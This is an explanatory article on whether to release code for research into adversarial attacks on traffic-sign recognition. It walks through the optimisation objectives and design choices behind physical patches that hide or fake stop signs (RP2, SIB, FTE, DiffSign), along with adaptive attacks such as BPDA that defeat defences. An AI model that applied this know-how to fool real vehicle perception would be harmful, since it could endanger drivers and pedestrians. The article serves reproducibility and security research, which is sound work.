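# Releasing source code for research on traffic-sign recognition and adversarial robustness

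## Traffic-sign recognition, attacks on it, and what a code release contains

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the car software that finds and reads road signs in camera images. Some cars only show the result as a dashboard icon, such as the current speed limit, while others brake in response to it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found TSR cameras at thirteen of them. Europe requires a related function, intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and reacts to speeding. The requirement has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to a memorandum by the European Commission (2021).

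Since about 2017, researchers have shown that a printed pattern can make traffic-sign recognition software miss or misread a sign. Papers describing new attacks still appear, including *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025) and *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025). Researchers have to decide what to publish with each paper. Code, trained models and data let other people check the result, but they may also save an attacker some work.

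Suppose a researcher named Alder and two colleagues design a pattern that keeps a sign detector from finding a stop sign. They film the altered sign from a moving car and report that the detector missed it in 80% of the frames. Their paper also proposes a defence, a retrained detector that finds most of the altered signs.

### From the camera frame to the brake

The software first has to find possible signs in the frame. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) built a pipeline that detects circles, crops each one, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a neural network, which classifies it as one of 43 sign types. The network gives each label a confidence score, and the pipeline discards low-scoring detections as false alarms. This step normally removes a round shop logo, because its score is low and its label changes from frame to frame.

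Many current systems also locate the sign with a neural network. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts a sign's bounding box and label in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, which is slower but generally considered more accurate.

A car sees the same sign in many frames, so the system must link those detections. Ordinary object tracking carries a detection forward for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues found that some commercial cars remember signs for much longer. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four car models they tested still had the sign in memory. They call this spatial memorization, in which the car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the spot, however long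 that takes.

In the tested cars, a new speed limit appeared on the dashboard only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit starts there. The dashboard has to show a stop sign earlier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires speed assistance to display the "perceived speed limit" and either warn the driver or hold the speed down. The system may combine cameras with maps, but a real numerical sign takes precedence over other information in the vehicle. The regulation lists vandalised and manipulated signs among the known sources of confusion, and it leaves the driver responsible throughout.

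Braking is the more serious response to a sign. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a feature that slows the car to a halt at stop signs it detects while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The page warns that the feature may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, place sign reading under perception, which supplies the parts of a self-driving system that predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. They stress that an error in one component need not become an error of the vehicle. The car may miss an object while it is still too far away to matter, or later tracking may make up for the gap. The 80% in the Alder paper therefore describes how a detector performed on some video frames. It does not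 measure whether any car would have driven through the junction, which is often harder to determine.

### What an attack computes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that the alteration is often so small that people still recognise the original, though patterns on road signs can be quite visible. The usual way to find one is to treat it as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

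$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and S is the set of allowed changes, for example those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. Training adjusts θ to lower L, while the attack keeps θ fixed and changes the picture to raise L.

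The model's gradient makes this practical because it gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. The standard method changes the pixels slightly in those directions, brings the picture back within the limit if the change exceeds it, and repeats.

Adversarial training, a common defence, uses the same formula. Developers search for the δ that most increases the loss on each training picture, then adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The result is usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Robust accuracy depends on the attacks used, so a new defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against that specific defence with knowledge of how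 it works. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

All of this concerns a fixed image file, but the distance, angle and lighting change as a camera approaches a real road sign. Adversarial examples made with the ordinary method often stop working under even minor changes like these, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had therefore concluded that physical attacks were not a threat worth considering.

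Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a distribution T of transformations t, each standing for one way in which the camera might receive the object (nearer, tilted, in poorer light), and maximises the average loss over all of them:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,\big[\, L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y) \,\big]$$

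The change still has to stay within a limit. In practice, the program draws a few new random transformations at each step and averages over them. The original version differs slightly from the formula above. It raises the probability of one chosen wrong label and subtracts a penalty for visible difference, which it measures on the transformed image that the classifier would receive.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to alter 1,000 photographs and put each through 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59. Generally, the wider the range of conditions an attack has to work in, the larger the change to the object has to be.

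Sitawarin and colleagues compared the two approaches on road signs. They altered images of 1,000 signs with an ordinary method and with their own version of the averaging method, then transformed the results at random. About 90% of the successful ordinary examples stopped working, compared with fewer than 4% of the averaged ones. These were computer simulations, and T is only a guess at how a real street will change an image, so researchers in this field also print their altered images and test them by driving past.

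### Hiding, appearing, and closed targets

Alder's pattern is a hiding attack, which makes the system fail to detect a real sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there. If a car stores detections in memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when a detection could be stored, whereas an appearing attack needs to work only once.

Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to detect the stop sign as it approaches the junction. If Alder's pattern hides the sign with probability 0.8 each time, the chance that it hides the sign all ten times is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An appearing attack that works with probability only 0.2 each time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect,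 means little without its unit. Hiding a sign in 80% of frames is a very different result from hiding it throughout 80% of drives past it.

The formulas above also require the model's gradient, and therefore the model itself. An attacker who has the model's weights and design has full, or "white-box", access. According to NIST, researchers usually study this case to find out how a system stands up to the worst possible adversary. The software in cars on sale is closed, and Wang and colleagues know of no general method for recovering how it works from outside.

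One way around this is to query the closed system repeatedly and learn from its answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is a small number for an online service but would take a great deal of driving in a test with a real car and stop sign. The other way is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model that is open to inspection, then tries it on the closed target. This may work because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but success is not guaranteed and depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Wang and colleagues used transfer attacks in their car tests, generating the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks with public versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN as surrogates.

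### The parts of a release

Computer scientists use the word "artifacts" for the materials behind a paper's results, other than its text. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a guide from ACM, the main professional society in computing, says these include software, scripts, input datasets and raw data. "The code" usually means some mixture of these, and a group can release any one without the others. If Alder's group published everything, the package would contain the following.

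| Part | In the Alder paper | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | The program that computes a hiding pattern for a given detector | Rerunning the attack, or trying it on other models and defences |
| Defence code | The program that retrains the detector | Testing the defence with attacks its authors did not try |
| Trained weights | The original and the retrained detector | Examining the very models behind the published figures |
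| Training and test data | Sign photographs, with the division into training and test sets | Retraining, and checking that no test picture got into the training |
| Evaluation scripts | The program that counts missed frames | Seeing exactly what "80%" is a percentage of |
| Settings | The limit on the change, the number of steps, the range of distances and lighting | Getting the same behaviour out of the same code |
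| Finished patterns | The image file that Alder sent to the printer | Repeating the physical test without recomputing anything |
| Logs of physical tests | Video, distances, speed, weather, failed runs | Checking the part of the paper that happened outdoors |

Some of these items matter more than they appear to. For example, the range T of distances and lighting largely determines what a pattern can withstand, yet a paper may describe it in half a sentence. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, a study of machine-learning papers at security conferences, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues scored each paper on whether it described its settings in full, in part or not at all. They also recorded whether the data split was fixed and whether the code came with instructions, and they looked for both a trained model and the code that trains it. With Alder's weights, a reader can test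 Alder's detector today, but would need the training code to see how the detector came to be that way.

*Rogue Signs* shows why evaluation scripts are useful in a code release. In the introduction, Sitawarin and colleagues define success in their drive-by test as the number of frames with the attacker's chosen label divided by the total number of frames. Their results, however, give 95.74% "of the detected frames" for altered traffic signs. The two percentages differ if the detector missed the sign in some frames. They released their code and data, so a reader could look there to see which denominator they used.

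### Checking a result, and the risk in publishing it

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same question with new data. Someone who runs Alder's scripts on Alder's video and gets 80% has reproduced the figure, while someone who writes a new program from the paper's description, prints a new pattern and films it in another town is trying to replicate the finding. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the society's definitions of the two words, so ACM badges from before mid-May 2020 use them the other way round, which can mislead readers of older computing papers.

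Reproduction takes less work than replication, and some conferences offer a version of it called artifact evaluation, in which a committee tries out the submitted material. But Olszewski and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the code contains a mistake, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong result. If Alder's script mistakenly counted blurred frames as missed signs, it would produce 80% on any computer. Rerunning the script would not reveal the error, though a reader might find it in the code, or a replication might expose it by producing a different number.

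Something is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. In EU export law, the term refers to civilian and military uses, according to University of Malta guidance, while an article in The Conversation treats it as an ethical idea about which uses are legitimate and which are destructive. Alder's attack code is dual-use in the ethical sense because the program that tests the retrained detector also makes patterns that hide stop signs. The argument over releasing it is mostly about marginal uplift, meaning how much the code would add to an attacker's ability beyond what the paper alone provides.

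Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected company first and publishing after an agreed time. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, describes it as sharing information among everyone with a stake in the flaw, eventually including the public. According to another CERT/CC text, its purpose is to reduce the adversary's advantage while a fix is under way. Wang and colleagues reported their successful attacks to the carmaker concerned. As part of their agreement with the companies, they named five car models in the paper without revealing which four they had tested.

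## Rebuilding traffic-sign attacks whose code was never released

Wang and colleagues tested published sign attacks on cars that anyone can buy. They looked for hiding attacks that researchers had printed, filmed and shown to work on a model other than the one used to compute the pattern, since such an attack is more likely to work against a car's closed software. RP2, SIB and FTE met these criteria. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three from the published descriptions, with advice from each attack's original researchers. Readers therefore have to judge how well the results apply to the original attacks.

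### The three attacks

RP2 hides a stop sign with two printed strips. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, computed the strips against the detector YOLO v2 by solving, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(M\delta) + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{s,b} P_{s,b}(\text{stop sign})\Big]$$

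The mask M confines the change δ to the strips. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes b in each cell s. The last term is the highest stop-sign probability among those boxes, averaged over random positions and rotations of the sign. To hide the sign, the program has to push that value below the detection threshold. The TV term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns worked badly from a distance. The NPS term penalises colours that printers reproduce poorly.

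Eykholt and colleagues stuck the strips on a real stop sign and filmed it outdoors, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the camera's view. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames (63.5%). They also ran their videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the pattern, and it missed the sign in 47 of 249 outdoor frames (18.9%).

SIB is named after *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues. They noticed that detectors recognise a stop sign more easily when it stands on a pole beside a road, so a pattern computed on a bare sign may fail in the street. Their program therefore pastes the altered sign into street photographs from an image search and averages the gradient over many such scenes. The stickers cover 20–25% of the sign. The attack was tested against YOLO v3 at distances of 5 to 25 metres, and worked in 60% of frames when the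 camera faced the sign head-on and in 83% at an angle of 60 degrees.

FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Jia, Lu and colleagues, who worked with YOLO v5 and a Chinese 40 km/h sign. They added blur and low resolution to the simulated viewing conditions, and optimised only against the ten most confident boxes that overlapped the sign by more than half. The hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames on a real road at 20 to 30 km/h. It also transferred to four other detectors, with success rates between 71.02% and 97.64%. The team put more than 1,000 video clips of the attack on a website, but a reader can't compute a new pattern from them.

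### The two versions of RP2

The statement that RP2 had no public code applies only to its attack on detectors. GitHub hosts code for an earlier attack on classifiers, which name the object in a picture but do not have to find it first. That code belongs to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. It is in the repository *robust physical perturbations*, from the account evtimovi, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The repository has one folder for a classifier of American road signs, one for German signs and one for everyday objects, but none for a detector.

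Wang and colleagues mean the detector paper. They cite it, their conference slides name the workshop where it appeared, and the 63.5% and 18.9% they quote come from it. So their statement is correct for the version they rebuilt, but it could easily mislead a reader who knows only the name "RP2".

The classifier code could not have served as a substitute. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected stop signs made with the classifier method. A detector has to find its own box around the sign and does not place it very precisely, so the pattern reaches the network at a slightly different size and position each time. When Eykholt and colleagues turned to detectors, their first patterns likewise failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture. They fixed this with a new loss,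 random placement of the sign and the smoothing term, all of which someone starting from the public repository would have had to write.

### How close the rebuilt attacks came

Wang and colleagues first tested each rebuilt attack on the same kind of model, and over the same distances, as its inventors had. The numbers below are the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Attack | Detector | Reported | Rebuilt |
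|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The three-point gap for RP2 means little because the original figure comes from only 230 frames of one short video. The rebuilt SIB does much better than the original, which is also a failure to reproduce it. The new version differs in some way that Wang and colleagues do not identify. They suspect the settings used to compute the pattern, the outdoor images collected to make it robust, and the adjustments for printing. They say they could not have matched the original set-ups exactly without the code.

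The rebuilt FTE matches the original's success rate of 98.7%, but two programs can reach the same rate with quite different patterns. The success rate was the only thing available to compare. With the original code, one could run both programs on the same sign and compare the patterns.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran the car tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock, and measured the light to keep it comparable between runs. They started each drive about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the distance at which the car normally detected it, and drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof.

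The team agreed with the carmakers to keep the cars anonymous, so the paper calls them C1 to C4. C1 displays only stop signs, C3 and C4 display only speed limits, and C2 displays both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The team tried the three attacks on each pair and computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

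Of the 30 combinations, only RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5 worked, both against C2 on the stop sign. Each succeeded in all three drives, and the other 28 failed in all three. FTE never worked, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle of an unnamed model.

The overall success rate is therefore 2 in 30, or 6.67%. Wang and colleagues compare this with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The contrast is real, but the two figures measure different things. The 51.6% is the mean of the three attacks' reported transfer rates (18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%), the shares of frames that fooled another research model. The 6.67% is the share of combinations in which a car failed to display a sign at the end of a whole approach.

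Three drives are also not many. An attack that worked on half of all drives would still fail on all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more attempts would have changed anything, because each drive already gave the car several chances to detect the sign and the results never varied. They stopped at three because changing the patterns by hand and circling back to the start took more than two hours per car. Thirty attempts per pattern would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely by then. Earlier researchers who tested cars had tried each attack once.

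I would be more careful with the estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023.

The calculation counts every car that five brands sold, but the team drove only one model from each of four brands and listed the fifth only as a decoy.

### Spatial memorization and the whole approach

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the failures. Only cars C2, C3 and C4 remembered signs. C1 showed no such memory, even after 20 seconds.

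If a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, a pattern that hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time will hide it for the whole approach only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An appearing attack that also works with probability 0.9 each time is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Real frames share the same print, camera and light, so they are not independent, and successes and failures tend to come in runs. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work on 90% of drives. If the attack instead failed at exactly one moment in every drive, perhaps always at close range, it would still succeed at 90% of moments but would never hide the sign for a whole drive. Eykholt and colleagues saw a pattern like the second in their videos, where YOLO v2 often found the stop sign once the stickers began to leave the camera's view.

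To allow for uneven results along the road, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches and measure the success rate f in each. They then combine the stretches into one score for hiding attacks and one for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

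Here d is the distance over which the detector can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can store a detection. The car covers the distance in d/v seconds, so it has d/(vt) chances to store a detection, and the exponent is each stretch's share of those chances. A hiding attack that always fails in one stretch and always works in another has an average success rate of 50% but a SysHA of zero. An appearing attack with the same success rates has a SysAA of 100%.

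The score depends heavily on t, which only the carmakers know. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If storing a sign takes one second, the car has roughly two chances to do so, and a pattern that works 90% of the time hides the sign on 79% of drives. If a single frame is enough, at 20 frames per second, the car has about 45 chances, and the same pattern hides the sign on less than 1% of drives. The car tests show only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the score over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three common speeds.

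The rebuilt attacks look much weaker on this measure, even against the models used to compute them. RP2 succeeds in 56.8% of frames but has a SysHA of 6.6%. FTE goes from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's appearing version fooled YOLO v3 in only about a third as many frames as its hiding version, yet it has a SysAA of 87.6%.

The new scores can also change how effective a design appears. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues proposed a nested pattern for appearing attacks, with a small sign-like image at the centre for short distances and a larger one around it for long distances. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this too without the original code, judging partly by eye how closely their version matched the original. Adding the pattern to RP2 raised the average success per frame by 22 points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. RP2 alone already succeeded at some point during nearly every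 approach to the sign.

### Whether the cars resisted or the attacks differed

The 28 failures could mean that the cars withstand these attacks, or that the rebuilt attacks are worse than the originals. The rebuilt attacks do work to some degree, since they produced patterns that hid signs from the original detectors. But that comparison cannot show whether the patterns transfer to unfamiliar models as well as the originals did, and an attack must transfer to succeed on a car whose model is not accessible.

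Wang and colleagues did measure transfer separately, on six research detectors, with stop signs at distances up to 30 metres.

| Attack | Transfer reported in the original paper | Transfer of the rebuilt attack | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |

The target models differ from those in the original papers, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the rebuilt RP2 transfers better than the original did and the rebuilt SIB only slightly worse, so poor rebuilding is unlikely to explain their failures. The original results also give good reason to expect those failures. YOLO v2 found the stop sign in 84 of the 230 frames that Eykholt and colleagues filmed, and SIB left the sign visible in about 40% of head-on frames. A car that needs to detect the sign only once would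 have had many chances. Most likely, these two attacks as published never hid a sign for a whole approach, regardless of who wrote the code.

FTE is different, because its original figures are high enough to predict some success on cars. Against YOLO v5, one of the two models used to compute the patterns for the cars, the rebuilt version reached 98.7% in the first comparison but 47.5% on stop signs over the full 30 metres, and 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. Wang and colleagues describe their results against the original detectors as similar to those in the original papers, which is fair for RP2 but not for FTE. The change of sign may explain part of the drop, since Jia, Lu and colleagues designed the attack for a Chinese speed limit sign. YOLO v5 still detected the stop sign almost every time at 15 to 20 metres, so the pattern was unlikely to fool a car at that distance, and its failure to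 do so is weak evidence about both the car and the original attack.

All six attacks on C1 failed even though it stores no signs, and the only two successes came against C2, which does store them, so memory does not fully explain the results either. C2's stop-sign detector seems unusually easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that cars receive new detector designs late, but they could not inspect the detector to check.

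The original FTE code would allow a fairly simple test. One could use the original and rebuilt code to compute patterns for the same sign and surrogate, print both, and drive the same car past them on the same afternoon. If neither pattern fooled the car, the explanation would be the car's robustness, but if only the rebuilt pattern failed, the explanation would be an error in the rebuilt code. The original code would need some adapting for the American signs used in the car tests, but it would still use the inventors' own method.

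Wang and colleagues promised to put their own code and data on the project's website. The site's text describes the cars, the attacks and the main observations, but mentions no code or data. Unless the team shares its code privately, the next group to test RP2, SIB or FTE will have to rebuild them again.

### Borrowed patterns and missing settings in the DiffSign study

Another group had the same problem in November 2025. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses an image generator to make an image resembling a poster or graffiti that a detector detects as a road sign. Two of its authors, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the car study. The team needed to run SIB and FTE for comparison to show that DiffSign improved on earlier work.

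The DiffSign team found no official source code for SIB, but Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave them finished patterns. The team pasted these into 1,000 simulated scenes and ran eight detectors on the results. SIB fooled YOLO v3, the model used to compute the patterns, in 98.6% of cases, but its success rate on the other seven detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight, compared with 17.0% for SIB.

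The borrowed SIB patterns made this test possible but also limited it, because they came from YOLO v3, while the team computed DiffSign on YOLO v5. With SIB's code, the team could have started both attacks from the same model. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 82.7% and 17.0% comes from the method and how much from the starting model.

The result is indirect evidence about the car tests. These were SIB's own patterns and they too transferred badly, but they were for the appearing version and were tested on a computer. Hingun (2023), in *REAP A Large Scale Realistic Adversarial Patch Benchmark*, built a more realistic simulation from over 14,000 photographed signs and found that success in simpler simulations did not predict how well an attack worked in practice.

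The DiffSign team had more trouble rebuilding FTE. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports many settings, including a learning rate of 0.1 for the hiding attack, a batch of 16 transformed images and the range of sizes at which the sign appears in the scene. It also lists the kinds of transformation, such as rotation, brightness and blur, but according to the DiffSign paper, it omits how strongly and how often to apply them, along with other settings for that step. The team tried to rebuild the attack anyway, decided that comparing success rates would be unfair, and left FTE out of that comparison.

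The team reported that DiffSign took 27 minutes to compute, SIB 47 and FTE 63, using their own versions of SIB and FTE. The FTE time is hard to interpret. The team attributes DiffSign's speed to its needing fewer rounds of random transformations, but they could not find FTE's settings for those rounds and had to guess, so a different guess might have given a different time.

DiffSign worked on two commercial cars, with an overall success rate of 97% over ten drives per scenario. Whatever protected the cars in the earlier study from attacks that hide signs evidently does not stop a good attack that makes false ones appear. This fits the way such systems remember signs, since a false sign has to be detected only briefly to be stored. The team promises to release the complete source code and all the generated patterns.

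### GRAPHITE, an attack with public code

An attack can be hard to rebuild even when its code is public, as Hamon and Junklewitz found in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked how seriously a security analyst should take a published sign attack, and proposed judging it partly by its reproducibility (whether someone can repeat it from the description or the code) and partly by its applicability (whether it works in real conditions). They chose GRAPHITE as their test case, partly because it came with documentation and code.

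GRAPHITE computes a patch that makes a classifier label one sign as another. It begins with a patch that typically covers the whole image and optimises it over 100 random transformations. If the patch works on at least 80% of them, GRAPHITE removes the regions that contribute least and repeats the process on the smaller area. It stops when the attack fails and keeps the last patch that worked.

Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version of an attack whose code had been published. Some settings they needed, including the step size and the number of iterations, appeared only in that code, which also had faults they had to repair. Their altered images differed from the original program's by an average of 0.011, which they estimated as a few steps of pixel intensity. Nobody could make this comparison for RP2, SIB or FTE, because it requires running the original program.

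The original program's patches worked on 77.53% of transformed images, and the rebuilt program's worked on 75.37%. When Hamon and Junklewitz switched to a different set of transformations, the figure fell to 54.97%. They concluded that GRAPHITE may be fitted too closely to its default transformations. The drop of about 20 points also suggests how much results can depend on the kind of setting that the DiffSign team could not find for FTE.

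The attack looked more fragile in further simulations. Its success rate started at 70%, fell to 23% when the perspective changed, and fell to 7% when the researchers also rotated the patch slightly, shifted the colours, and raised the brightness and saturation. They then printed patches on ordinary office paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had little effect, but a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked.

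They concluded that two people with the right expertise but limited time could not set up a reliable way of making physical patches. They had matched the published figures on a computer only after considerable work, and they argued that this difficulty should lower an analyst's estimate of the threat. The argument seems sound for the attack as they found it, but part of the difficulty came from faulty code and undocumented settings, which someone has to sort out only once. Hamon and Junklewitz have since done much of that work and published their own code.

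## Checking robustness claims with released code

Outsiders can test a published defence more conclusively than a published attack. When a rebuilt attack fails on a car, as with RP2, SIB and FTE, the cause may be either the car or the way the attack was rebuilt. A defence comes with a robustness claim about one particular model. Outsiders need that model to search for a better attack, and finding one shows that the claimed robustness was too high.

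### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy should ideally count only the test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a few attack programs and count the pictures on which all of them fail. The model may still misclassify some of those pictures under a change that the programs missed.

For n test pictures x with correct labels y, the true robust accuracy R* and the measured one R_A are related as follows:

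$$R^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]=R_A$$

Here f is the model, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The minimum on the left is over all allowed changes S, while the minimum on the right is only over A, the attacks that somebody has tried. Adding an attack to A can lower R_A but cannot raise it.

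Suppose one attack fools the model on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on pictures 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the model withstands both attacks on only four pictures, so the combined figure is 40%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend reporting the combined figure. They also point out that a single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. A few defences come with a mathematical proof of this, but for the rest, a new attack could still lower the reported accuracy.

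An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the model attacked and the limit on changes used, so attacking an imperfect copy proves nothing about the original model.

### How 60% can become 2%

Suppose Alder's group proposes a defence that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before a classifier reads the sign. The group hopes that rounding will remove small malicious changes.

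Suppose a classifier rounds the brightness of a single pixel to one decimal place, computes 4 × brightness − 1.8, and answers "stop sign" if the result is positive. A brightness of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.2 and the right answer. An attacker who may change the brightness by up to 0.1 could make the answer wrong by lowering it to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and gives a score of −0.2. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and after a tiny change, to 0.519 for example, the brightness still rounds to 0.5. The score stays the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack program no direction to follow.

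Alder tests the defence on 100 pictures, 95 of which the classifier reads correctly without an attack. The standard attack program starts from a random change within the limit, and this change happens to fool the classifier on 35 of those 95 pictures. On the other 60, the program never moves from its starting point. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%.

A reader then downloads the code, notices the rounding and writes an adaptive attack. The attack keeps the rounding when it runs the classifier but ignores it when it computes the gradient. The gradient is now 4, so the attack darkens the pixel until the classification changes. The reader runs the resulting pictures through the unmodified defence, which misclassifies 58 of the remaining 60. The defence's robust accuracy was therefore at most 2% even when Alder measured 60%.

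For this check, the reader needs the preprocessing code, because the weakness lies in the rounding, and the trained weights, because the gradient depends on them. A retrained model could have a different robust accuracy. The reader also needs the original limit on how much an attack may change an image, since an attack with a looser limit would be unfair. Alder's attack code is less essential, but running it would show that the original search had stalled.

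Measured robustness can fall sharply when the attacker knows about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents on images of web-shop pages. Compressing the image as a JPEG gave a robust accuracy of 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression, and 8.3% against one who did. Adding random noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively.

### Obfuscated gradients

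Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients", meaning that a defence leaves the attacker without a usable gradient but does not remove the harmful changes. Causes include rounding and random steps inside the defence, which make the gradient differ on every run. Very long chains of computation can also shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes attacks on three kinds of defence that obscure the gradient. For defences with steps such as rounding, the attack runs the defence normally but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many runs, using the expectation method behind the 3D-printed turtle. For defences with long computations, it rewrites the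 problem in terms of other variables.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were said to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its inventors had ruled out a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They could not lower the figures reported for adversarial training, so their check supported the claim that it works against such attackers.

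Thermometer encoding, another of the defeated defences, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy under an attack with full access to the model. Yet examples computed on a different model cut accuracy to 67%. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can. A careful reader could therefore have suspected the 80% from the paper, but finding a better figure required running the model. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved by itself.

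At the time, only four of the defences they studied had complete public code. They released their own versions of all of them, and one later turned out to contain a mistake.

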